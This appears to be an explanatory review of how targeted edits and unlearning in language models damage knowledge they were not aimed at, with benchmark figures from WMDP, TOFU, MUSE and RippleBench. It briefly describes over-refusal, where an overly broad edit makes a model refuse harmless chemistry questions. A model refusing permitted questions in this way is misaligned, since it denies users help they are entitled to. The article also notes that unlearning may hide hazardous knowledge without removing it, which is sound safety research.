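# Limiting Collateral Damage from Targeted Edits to a Language Model's Knowledge and Values

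## What a targeted edit is and what it can damage

Everything a language model learns in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers used to predict the next word from the input text. A targeted edit changes the weights of a trained model and is meant to alter one piece of knowledge, one behavior or one value and nothing else. Edits seldom stay that narrow. Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge, ability or safety behavior that the developer did not mean to change.

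Some edits remove knowledge, which researchers usually call unlearning. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote several thousand multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They then edited Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, to make it fail the biology and cybersecurity questions. Its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects from law to physics, its accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which the edit was not meant to remove.

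Other edits correct a fact. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses BBC stories as test material, and one of them reports that the MP Stuart McDonald became treasurer of the Scottish National Party. A model with older training data will name a predecessor when asked who holds the post. Its developer wants it to name McDonald however a user phrases the question, without changing its answers about the party's other officers.

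An edit can also change a value or a refusal policy. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop helping people build bombs. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that this request doesn't specify whether the model should withhold only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry as well. An edit that is too broad causes over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless chemistry questions because they resemble harmful ones.

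The clean alternative to a targeted edit is to retrain the model from scratch on better data, and the main obstacle is cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on computing in 2024 just for the final training runs behind its released models. Unlearning by the usual methods takes minutes on a single high-end chip, and *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) computes its edit in seconds, though on far smaller models, so the comparison is loose. Deletion requests also keep arriving, and Lee and colleagues note that European data protection law gives a provider 30 days for each one. Retraining also helps only if the developer knows which documents to leave out, and *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) notes that the records responsible for a fact or a capability may be unknown.

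### How an edit changes the weights

Most edits are short runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of examples. Training reduces a loss, a number that is lower when the model's output matches the examples better. For text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text. The gradient of the loss is how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. Fine-tuning repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

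Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the number of parameters to train. The developer freezes a weight matrix and trains only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 correction has 131,072 parameters, less than 1% as many. The correction's small size doesn't by itself prevent collateral damage, because the correction still acts on every input that passes through the matrix.

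An unlearning edit usually uses two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of the knowledge to remove, which for Zephyr were biology papers and documents from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain set contains examples that help preserve the model's other knowledge. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts, but they used general Wikipedia text as the retain set because their edit worked better when the retained text looked nothing like the forget set. They blame that choice for the lost virology knowledge, because nothing in the retain set distinguished ordinary biology from dangerous biology.

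Training on retained examples during an edit is a form of replay, which mixes earlier training data, or a substitute for it, into later training so that the model forgets less. Replay comes from continual learning, the study of models that learn one thing after another.

The developer can also use retained text that has no correct answers attached, by requiring only that the edited model's predictions on it stay close to the original's. KL divergence measures the gap. If the original model gives the next token $w$ a probability $p(w)$ and the edited model gives it $q(w)$, the divergence is $\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$, which is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. If the original splits its probability 0.9 to 0.1 between two words and the edited model splits it 0.6 to 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23.

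### Common methods and tests

Four unlearning methods appear in nearly every comparison. One of them, gradient ascent, reverses training by updating the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that models trained this way soon produce gibberish on every input. The loss has no upper limit, and the weight updates do not shrink once the model has forgotten an answer.

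Gradient difference adds the retain set to the same procedure, minimizing $-L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$, usually with $\lambda = 1$. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *GRU* that the forget term tends to dominate the updates, so abilities meant to be retained can still degrade badly.

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) to reduce the collapse caused by gradient ascent. NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent update for each forget example by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks toward 0 as the model's probability for that example drops below its original value. Examples the model has already forgotten therefore have little further effect on the weights. In their theoretical analysis, the model moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent.

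Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the numbers a network computes at its inner layers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes RMU as pushing the activations for forget text toward a random vector while keeping those for retained text near their original values. The Zephyr figures come from a closely related method, CUT, which pushes activations toward a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject.

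Besides WMDP and MMLU, the tests TOFU and MUSE come up often. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes models on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, then tests whether they can be made to forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors while remembering the rest. MUSE tests whether a model can be made to forget news articles or the Harry Potter books, and scores it on six criteria, including verbatim recall, privacy and remaining usefulness.

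### The problem as a set of limits

Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones. The developer's problem is then

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{edit}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_0)\le \varepsilon_i\quad\text{for every protected ability } i.$$

$L_{\text{edit}}$ is low when the edit has worked. For a correction, it can be the ordinary loss on the new answer; for a refusal policy, the loss on the desired refusals; and for unlearning, the forget loss with its sign reversed. Each $L_i$ is the average loss on examples of one ability, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the damage to that ability the developer will accept. The abilities should include refusing harmful requests, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken this.

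Gradient difference handles the same conflict with a weighted sum. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) argues that the weight must be retuned for each case and still gives no explicit control over the damage, whereas a limit sets the permitted damage directly. The original model always satisfies the limits because it is unchanged, so very tight limits weaken the edit but never make the problem unsolvable.

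Some formulations instead require a minimum amount of forgetting. *SAUL* (2026) minimizes the retained loss subject to that requirement. *GRIN+* (2026) also caps the retained loss and looks for the smallest weight change that meets both limits. There may be no such change if the unwanted and wanted knowledge overlap enough.

The index $i$ matters because most methods pool all the retained examples and limit only the average rise in loss, which can hide a ruined ability. Suppose a developer protects ten abilities and allows a rise in loss of 0.05. After the edit, loss has risen by 0.01 on nine of them and by 0.40 on virology. The average rise is 0.049, so the edit passes, even though the rise on virology is eight times the limit and the model's typical probability for a correct token in that subject has dropped by a third.

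The pooled average loss hides damage to a topic more when that topic supplies little of the retained text. If virology supplies 1% of the retained examples and nothing else changes, a rise of 5 in its loss raises the pooled average by only 0.05, even though correct tokens in virology text become about 150 times less likely.

Zephyr's 1.5-point fall on MMLU could likewise hide serious losses in virology and computer security. With 57 subjects of equal weight, a 30-point drop in two of them lowers the average by only about one point. Maini and colleagues designed TOFU's score for general usefulness with this problem in mind. It is the harmonic mean of nine measurements, so a single low one pulls it down sharply. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary mean of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30. The low harmonic mean shows that something failed, but the developer needs a separate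 limit for each ability to identify which one.

Separate limits also let a developer protect some abilities more strictly than others, though no formulation protects an ability that the developer forgot to list. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) splits the retained data into examples closely related to the target and the rest. The first stage of its method raises the forget loss as far as possible while holding the loss on the unrelated examples at exactly its original value. The closely related examples have no such guarantee at this stage, even though damage tends to be worst near the target.

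### Damage compared with what

The constraint measures damage relative to the original model, a choice that is disputable for unlearning. Yoon and colleagues want to use the term "machine unlearning" only for the goal of producing a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. On that view, damage should be measured against the retrained model rather than the original.

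The same edit can succeed by one of these standards and fail by the other. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on mathematical reasoning examples without permission and now has to remove their influence. Suppose the edited model is worse at mathematics in general. That loss is collateral damage if the edited model is compared with the original, but it may be correct if the comparison is with a model that never saw the examples. Some of the general skill may have come from those examples, in which case an edit that preserved all of it would have failed by the second standard.

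A model retrained without the forget set will still get some answers about it partly right from context, so an edited model that scores zero on that set has gone too far. Lee and colleagues count this as a privacy failure because an abnormally high loss on a text is a clue that the text was once in the training data.

Hardly anyone has a retrained model to compare against. TOFU allows a stand-in that takes little compute, because its fictional authors appear only in the fine-tuning data. A fresh copy of the model is fine-tuned on the retain set alone, and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) treats the result as an approximation of ideal unlearning. A statistical test then checks whether the edited model can be distinguished from the stand-in by how strongly each favors correct answers about the forgotten authors. WMDP has no equivalent, because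 no defined list of documents accounts for a model's hazardous knowledge. Correcting a fact or changing a refusal policy needn't involve deleting data at all. For these edits, the original model is the only practical reference for what should stay the same.

### Two meanings of "bound"

People use the word "bound" for a claim that an edit does at most a certain amount of damage, whether the claim rests on a proof or on tests.

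A proved bound holds wherever its stated assumptions hold. For instance, Wang and colleagues compare each unlearning step with the gradient of the retained loss and remove any part of the step that would raise that loss. To a first approximation, the retained loss then cannot increase. This argument assumes steps small enough that the loss changes linearly, and it applies only to the retained data used to compute the gradient.

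A measured ceiling is the largest loss found on a chosen set of tests. For example, "MMLU fell by no more than 1.5 points" describes one model, one edit and one exam. When Li and colleagues applied the same method to the larger Yi-34B, MMLU fell by 3.9 points. Xu and colleagues similarly say that passing tests supports a claim only under the conditions tested, while a certificate needs a proof whose assumptions cover the model, the data and the uses in question.

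The same caution applies to judging whether the edit worked. A low score on WMDP shows only that the model reveals little under one style of questioning, and the knowledge may still be there. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly released models that had undergone unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity portion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

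## Why an edit reaches knowledge it was not aimed at

A language model stores different facts in overlapping sets of weights. Many of the weights that help it answer a question about a dangerous virus also help it answer one about the flu, so an edit that changes them to alter the first answer also alters the second. A standard approximation from calculus shows what determines the size of this side effect.

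### Slope and curvature

Let $q$ be an example the developer did not mean to touch, such as a question about flu vaccines, and let $L_q$ be the model's loss on it. The edit adds a list of numbers $d$, one for each weight, to the original weights $\theta_0$. If the changes are small, then

$$L_q(\theta_0+d)-L_q(\theta_0)\;\approx\; g_q\cdot d+\tfrac12\,d^\top H_q\,d.$$

The gradient $g_q$ gives the slope of the loss on $q$ for each weight. The first term is the sum of each slope times the change in that weight. Suppose a model has only two weights. One has slope 2 and rises by 0.03, and the other has slope −1 and rises by 0.02. The loss on $q$ then rises by about 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04.

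The second term accounts for how the slopes change as the weights move. The Hessian matrix $H_q$ holds the rates of that change, called the curvature of the loss. At the bottom of a valley the ground is level, but a step in any direction leads uphill, more steeply in a gorge than in a wide basin. For a single weight with curvature $h$, the second term is $\tfrac12hd^2$, so a step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if $h$ is 100 and by 0.0005 if $h$ is 0.1. Doubling the step doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

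Suppose the edit is one small step of gradient ascent on a forget example $f$, so that $d=\eta g_f$ for some step size $\eta$. The first term becomes $\eta\, g_q\cdot g_f$. This inner product is large when the two gradients point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1. If the gradients are equally long and their cosine is 0.8, the first term raises the loss on $q$ by 80% as much as the loss on $f$. An edit that teaches a new answer uses gradient descent instead, so the sign flips and the loss on $q$ rises when the gradients point in opposite directions.

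The gradients of forget and retained examples can point in almost the same direction. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reports cosine similarities of 0.990 and 0.999 between them in two image classifiers. Both figures are from before grokking, a late stage of training when a network that fitted its training examples long before begins to generalize well. At these values, a step along the forget gradient raises the loss on retained examples almost as directly as the loss on forget examples.

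Curvature matters most when the slope is close to zero. Training stops near a low point of the loss, where the slope is small, so *PLATE* (2026) argues that the second term dominates the damage from small updates to a well-trained model. In *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, Störk (2026) proves that replacing $H_q$ with a weighted average of the curvature along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones makes the formula exact for edits of any size. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) bounds the damage using the length of the weight change and the largest curvature in any direction. This is a worst-case bound because it assumes the whole change lies along the direction of largest curvature.

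Steep directions are rare, but a real update can lie along them far more than a random one would. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* by training networks on one task and then another. Nearly 10% of the second task's update lay along the steepest 0.06% of directions for the first, and a random change of the same length caused negligible forgetting. The effect persisted when the first task was recognizing images and the second was judging the sentiment of sentences. Estimates using only the slope missed most of the forgetting and sometimes predicted an improvement. Adding curvature captured the early rise in forgetting.

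These networks had learned the first task thoroughly. In a language model, the slope can be near zero on average over its training text but far from zero on virology alone, because the slopes for different subjects can cancel out. Both terms can then matter for a narrow topic, which limits methods that remove only the first, such as the gradient correction by Wang and colleagues described earlier.

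### Damage near a forgotten example

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) worked out where the damage occurs in models simple enough to solve on paper. They measured damage by comparing the edited model with one retrained without the forgotten data.

They start with linear regression, which describes each example by a list of features $x$, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to make a prediction. The developer wants to forget a single example $x_f$ and takes several steps of gradient ascent on its squared error. Each step adds some multiple of $x_f$ to the weights. The prediction for a retained example $x_q$ therefore shifts in proportion to $x_q\cdot x_f$, the alignment of the two lists of features. Squaring the error turns a shift of $s$ into extra loss of $s^2$, plus a cross term that averages out to nearly zero when there is plenty of training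 data. The result is

$$\text{excess loss on } q\;\approx\;(x_q\cdot x_f)^2\;c\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data. The factor $c$ depends on the forgotten example and on the number and size of the steps, but is the same for every $q$. In terms of the earlier expansion, the cross term is the slope term and $s^2$ is the curvature term, so here nearly all the expected damage comes from curvature.

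Suppose every feature vector has length 1. The damage is $0.64\,c\sigma^2$ for a retained example with alignment 0.8 and $0.01\,c\sigma^2$ for one with alignment 0.1, a 64-fold difference. After ten steps of size 0.05, $c$ is about 2.5, so the expected loss rises from about $\sigma^2$ to $2.6\sigma^2$ on the more aligned example and by 2.5% on the less aligned one. Ten more steps multiply both increases by about 13, which keeps the ratio at 64 but leaves the loss on the less aligned example about a third above its starting value.

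Dolgova and Stich next consider random labeling, in which the developer trains the model on the forget examples with labels chosen by coin flip. The model is now logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features, the logit, into a probability. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a logit of 4 gives 98%. They assume at least as many features as examples, so the model can fit all its training targets exactly.

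With one forget example and features of length 1, a retained example's logit changes by its alignment with the forgotten example times the change in that example's logit. This ignores weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero. If random labels lower the forgotten logit from 4 to 0, a retained example that also started at 4 drops to 0.8 (a probability of 69%) when its alignment is 0.8, but only to 3.6 (97%) when its alignment is 0.1. With many forget examples, the damage depends on how much of $x_q$ some combination of their features can reproduce. If the developer adds weight decay and trains until the weights settle, every logit approaches zero and the model ends up guessing on all inputs.

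### Why retained data alone doesn't repair it

The obvious fix is to train on retained examples during the edit. Dolgova and Stich analyze a favorable case of this, in which the model trains on every retained example with its true label until the weights converge, in the limit of very weak weight decay. The edited model then agrees with the retrained model on every retained example, but may still disagree with it on new queries near the forgotten data.

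A case with two features shows why. The retained example is (1, 0), with a logit of 4, and the forgotten one is (0.8, 0.6). The smallest weights that fit the retained example are (4, 0), and these are what retraining would produce. Random labeling with retained data has to satisfy two demands, a logit of 4 on the retained example and 0 on the forgotten one, which forces the weights to (4, −5.33). The two models now give these results:

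| Input | Retrained model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Retained example (1, 0) | 98% | 98% |
| New query halfway to the forgotten example (0.9, 0.3) | 97% | 88% |
| New query close to the forgotten example (0.82, 0.54) | 96% | 60% |

The retained example fixes the first weight but does not constrain the second, because its second feature is zero. The random label therefore sets the second weight, which worsens the model's predictions for any new query that uses the second feature. More retained examples would fix more of the weights. But under Dolgova and Stich's assumptions, every forgotten example has some component that no combination of retained examples can reproduce, so even the full retain set cannot fix all the weights.

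A developer who edits a language model usually has only a small sample of its training data and is probably worse off. A model can also score perfectly on the examples used to protect it while failing on similar ones, so tests for collateral damage need fresh questions close to the target.

Dolgova and Stich trace the gap to what they call target mismatch. In the two-feature case, a retrained model would give the forgotten example a logit of 3.2 because it resembles the retained one. Random labeling trains the model toward 0, and the error carries over to similar examples. They conclude that the developer should both train on retained data and choose better targets for the forget set.

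### Tests on images and a remedy

Dolgova and Stich made a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST forget the digit 9, once by gradient ascent and once by random labeling. In both cases, the remaining digits that the network represents most like a 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

Their main experiment uses CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They deleted only half of the training images of couches, so a well-edited model should still recognize couches about as well as a retrained model. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

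| Method | Deleted couches | Retained couches | Unseen couches | All unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 72.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% | 69.6% |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% | 71.5% |
| Random labeling | 73.2% | 88.2% | 50.2% | 67.9% |
| AMUN | 67.4% | 87.0% | 54.4% | 72.6% |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% | 70.8% |

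Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the retained couches to about the same level as on the deleted ones. Influence unlearning, which estimates how deleting the examples would have changed the weights, reduced accuracy by only 0.6 points across all unseen images but by 17.6 points on unseen couches. Random labeling did not reduce average accuracy on unseen couches, but it reduced accuracy by 11 points on retained couches and by over 4 points across all unseen images.

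Dolgova and Stich's remedy for target mismatch, Local Teacher Distillation, replaces the random labels with a guess at what a retrained model would predict. The developer first finds the 1,000 retained images that the original model represents most like the forget set, then trains a much smaller model, the teacher, on those images alone. The teacher is not trained on the deleted couches, and its predictions for them become the new targets. The developer then fine-tunes the original model on the couches with these targets and on the retained images with their true labels.

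The resulting model differed from a retrained one by an average of 2.4 points across four measures: accuracy on deleted, retained and unseen images, and a test of whether the deleted images still look like training data. The next best method differed by 6.6 points. On couches alone, the average difference was 4.9 points, compared with 12.4 for the next best method. The procedure took 227 seconds, while retraining took 1,559 and gradient ascent took under 2.

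The result depends heavily on which retained images the teacher is trained on. The teacher classified 47.9% of the deleted couches correctly, close to the retrained model's 47.4%. A teacher trained on randomly chosen retained images classified only 0.3% correctly, and the model edited with its predictions classified 20.0% correctly.

The remedy is weakest on unseen neighbors of the deleted images, where the theory predicts trouble. Dolgova and Stich repeated the experiment on five other classes, including sharks and oak trees. In all six, the edited model was 4.6 to 12.9 points less accurate than the retrained one on unseen images of the affected class. AMUN, a rival method, stayed within 5 points of the retrained model on every class, but its accuracy on the deleted images was 7 to 20 points higher than a retrained model's. When Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couches, accuracy on the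 rest fell to 75.6% with their method, compared with 98.8% for a retrained model and 32.4% for gradient ascent.

### What carries over to language models

The exact formulas don't carry over to language models. They assume fixed features, but an edit to a language model can also change the features by altering the early layers that compute them. They also assume that the model fits its training data perfectly, and no language model fits its original training text that well. Depth also affects forgetting. Peng and colleagues found that forgetting in single-layer networks depends mainly on how the two tasks' data are related, while in deeper networks updates move along steep directions even when the data have little in common.

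The local teacher would also be hard to reproduce for a language model. A small model trained from scratch on a thousand documents would be too poor a guide, and one that starts from pretrained weights may already contain the knowledge to be removed. Dolgova and Stich had a similar problem when they built a teacher on the original network's features. It recognized 98.5% of the couches that were meant to be forgotten, and the edited model forgot almost nothing.

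A weaker claim does hold for language models. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) prove in *GONE* that if an edit moves the internal representation of one input, it must also move the representations of all inputs within a certain distance. The proof assumes only that the edit is small and that representations change smoothly with the input and the weights. This movement doesn't necessarily make the answers worse.

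Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, used reinforcement learning to make language models forget facts about real people, rewarding refusals and penalizing mentions of the forgotten details. They then compared each retained answer with the original model's and found that, as in the image classifiers, answers deteriorated more when the example's representation was closer to the forget set. Drawing the nearest retained examples more often during training raised the retention score by 9.9% with one learning algorithm and 8.9% with another, but the scores still reached only 67.7 and 71.1, compared with 87.6 before the edit.

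Xu and colleagues had no retrained model to supply better targets, so they looked at how a model responds to questions about things it has never learned. They invented 50 facts and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when probability is spread over more words. It averaged 3.96 on the invented facts and 1.42 on real ones the model knew. They therefore train the model toward higher entropy on the facts it should forget, as a rough substitute for targets from a retrained model.

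Damage in language models also seems to fade much more slowly with distance than in the 64-fold example. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) applied gradient ascent to Llama-3.1-8B on passages from Wikipedia and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Perplexity rose 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on others about the same topic and 2.4-fold on passages about unrelated topics. In terms of loss, the rise on unrelated passages was roughly half that on the forgotten ones. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions for the same three groups dropped by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points. A likely reason is that all English prose shares grammar and common words, so no two passages have an alignment near zero. These gradient-ascent runs used no retained data, and two gentler methods did far less damage.

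Distance in meaning is also an imperfect guide to which facts an edit will affect. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that some affected facts had no evident connection to the edit, as when changing a political fact altered an answer about music. It also tested a proposal from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) to use the cosine between two facts' gradients to predict whether editing one would affect the other. Across five editing methods and three language models, the rank correlation between gradient cosine and the size of the side effect ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. The similarity of the two facts' representations at a single middle layer was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.92.

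Correlations like these don't prove that shared representations cause the damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) provides more direct evidence from small language models trained to separate biology from other knowledge to varying degrees. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about four times less of the knowledge they were meant to keep under two of the three unlearning methods.

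## Measuring how far the damage from unlearning spreads

Unlearning tends to do less damage to topics less related to the target, and most MMLU subjects have little to do with any particular forget set. A developer who tests only on MMLU can therefore miss a large loss on closely related topics.

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in small open models that they made forget four topics one after another: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, they also wrote harmless questions and grouped them into tiers by how closely they relate to the topic. For the Challenger disaster, the closest tier covers other facts about the same shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. More distant tiers cover other accidents and other space missions.

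Gradient difference lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy only from 58.0% to 57.2% on MMLU, but from 44.0% to 17.3% on the closest tier. With Ministral-3-3B, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 65.6% on MMLU, but fell from 38.7% to 12.0% on the closest tier and from 58.8% to 38.6% on the five most distant tiers.

Distance alone can't explain why a 20-point loss on distant topics didn't show up on MMLU. MMLU's four-option multiple-choice format probably matters too, because a model may still recognize an answer that it can no longer produce unaided. Peleg and colleagues' questions require the model to produce the answer itself.

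### Damage at every distance

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automatic way to write test questions about topics at many distances from a target. The paper uses it to plot the ripple effect, the change an edit causes in related topics. Earlier work used the term for the logical consequences of an edited fact. The paper applies the method to the biology part of WMDP in four steps.

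1. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, reads each of the 1,273 WMDP questions and names the Wikipedia topic it tests. A question about how anthrax toxin forms becomes *Bacillus anthracis*. This gives 584 topics.
2. Another model converts every article in the English Wikipedia into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. For each topic, a search program retrieves the 1,000 articles with the most similar embeddings.
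3. Claude extracts five to ten facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions based on them. Many articles are neighbors of several topics, so the total is 352,961 different questions.
4. The original and edited models answer all the questions. Rinberg and colleagues subtract the edited model's accuracy from the original's and average the difference over all articles at the same distance.

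For a target topic $c$ and neighboring topics $c'$, the resulting curve is

$$R(x)=\mathbb{E}_{c'\,:\,d(c,c')=x}\big[U(\theta_0,c')-U(\theta,c')\big],$$

where $U$ is accuracy on a topic and $d$ is distance. Distance can be the cosine similarity of two embeddings or simply an article's rank in the search results. The ranks for influenza B virus give a feel for the scale:

| Rank | Examples of articles |
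|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| Above 500 | Berkeley DB (database software), lists of films |

The same rank can mean a different degree of relatedness for different topics. An article at rank 400 may still be related to influenza, while one at rank 50 may have little to do with the Hadza people of Tanzania. Ambiguous names also cause errors. For example, the neighbors of the herbicide Agent Orange include the blood orange and an album called Agent Orange.

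Rinberg and colleagues had crowd workers check the distances. Workers picked the closer of two articles 85–97% of the time when one was among the ten closest to the target and the other was far away, but did no better than chance when both were far away. Broad bands of distance are therefore more meaningful than individual ranks. Workers also found the questions about equally hard at every distance, so the curves are unlikely to come from harder questions near the target.

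The main experiment tests eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All eight reduce accuracy most on topics near the target, but their effects on more distant topics differ. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate a model that lacks knowledge of the subject, accuracy recovers smoothly with distance. With gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to make the removal hard to undo, accuracy losses are large at every distance. Two methods that change activations, Representation Rerouting and PB&J, leave accuracy on distant topics almost intact. An earlier study scored the same methods on MMLU and reported minimal losses.

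The heights of the worst curves may be unreliable because the correct answer is B or C for 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the measured losses, since both models answer the same questions, but that is true only if the edit doesn't change which letters the model favors. A model that knows nothing scores 44% by always answering C and 10% by always answering A.

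### Does the curve depend on the method or the model?

Rinberg and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. They found that the same method produced nearly identical curves across models, with similar losses near the target and similar recovery with distance. They conclude that the curve depends mainly on the method, not the base model. But ELM was the only method they tested on all four model families, and they tested RMU only on Llama and Zephyr.

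The size of the effect can vary between models. In experiments by Su and colleagues, gradient ascent with the same settings raised perplexity on the forgotten passages 5.2-fold in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.9-fold in Qwen2.5-7B. A developer could reasonably use published curves to choose between methods, but would still have to measure the damage on the model being edited.

The curves also show that the edited models remain much more accurate on the closest neighbors of the WMDP questions than on the WMDP questions themselves. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concept mostly intact. A more favorable reading is that the edits are precise, since the neighboring questions test encyclopedia facts, many of them harmless, which a precise edit would also spare.

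Distance alone doesn't show which losses are unwanted. The closest neighbor of the 2001 anthrax attacks is an article on anthrax weaponization, which a developer may be glad for the model to forget. But some facts should be kept even though they appear in a document being forgotten, because retained documents contain them too. *DUSK* (2025) gives the example of a news article about an earthquake in Japan that Wikipedia also describes. A developer who has to remove the article should remove its wording but keep the publicly documented facts.

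### Predicting the damage before an edit

A RippleBench curve is available only after the edit. Su and colleagues tried to predict the damage beforehand. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, built 100 forget sets of 50 passages each and ran a separate edit for each set. They then measured the impact on the forgotten passages, other passages on the same topic and passages on the other nine topics.

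On average, the impact decreased from layer to layer for all three unlearning methods and both models tested. The size of the impact was far less consistent. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forgotten passages by only 5% to 65%. UNDIAL trains the model toward a version of its own predictions that makes the target words less likely. Unlearning some topics also caused broader damage than unlearning others with identical settings.

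To compare edits of different strength, Su and colleagues divide the damage by the amount of forgetting:

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\text{perplexity on other text after}/\text{before})}{\log(\text{perplexity on forgotten text after}/\text{before})}.$$

A value of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means that the other text was damaged as much as the target. For gradient ascent on Llama, the ratio calculated from average perplexities is about 0.81 for text on the same topic and 0.54 for text on other topics. The ratio is only a partial correction because damage may not be proportional to forgetting once curvature matters.

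The predictions use 80 features of the texts and their embeddings, with no information from the edited model. Su and colleagues fitted three kinds of regression model and tested them on a topic excluded from training. The best of the three explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in $\rho$, depending on the unlearning method and language model. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which regression model to trust. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three explained 75%, 50% and 26% of the variation.

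It is less clear how well the predictions rank cases from least to most damage. In one set of results, obtained by leaving out each training topic in turn, Su and colleagues report rank correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL. A control experiment on Llama with the same procedure gives only 0.54 and 0.59. Even at the lower correlations, the predictions would help a developer decide which forget sets to examine first, but they are too weak to replace a test after the edit.

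The distance between the average embeddings of the two texts was the strongest single predictor. In the control experiment, predictions based only on how these averages compare reached rank correlations of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. Using the full set of features raised the correlations to 0.54 for gradient ascent and 0.56 for NPO but didn't improve the one for UNDIAL.

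### Harmless questions in a hazardous context

An edited model can also fail on a harmless question because of the text around it. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, define forget-adjacent utility as accuracy on questions with harmless answers when the prompt also mentions the removed subject. They measure it in three ways on models that have unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material:

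- They replace a wrong option in an MMLU question with a term from the removed subject. A question about scar tissue, for instance, gets "SARS-CoV-2" as option D.
- They put a WMDP question and its answer before an unrelated MMLU question.
- They add a short label such as "biosecurity risk" before a question that may be about accounting.

In one run, Zephyr-7B edited with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU but only 29.4% when a hazardous example preceded the question, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The unedited model still scored 55.9% with the example, so the example alone doesn't explain the drop. The table gives averages over ten runs. RMU-LAT is a variant of RMU that adds simulated attacks on the activations during training, and RA² is Ling and colleagues' own method.

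| Zephyr-7B | WMDP | MMLU | Altered wrong option | After hazardous example | After biosecurity label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 53.9% | 58.1% | 61.1% | 55.9% | 53.1% |
| RMU | 27.6% | 56.5% | 52.6% | 29.5% | 50.2% |
| RMU-LAT | 29.7% | 57.5% | 46.7% | 24.5% | 42.3% |
| RA² | 29.5% | 56.6% | 56.9% | 42.2% | 56.7% |

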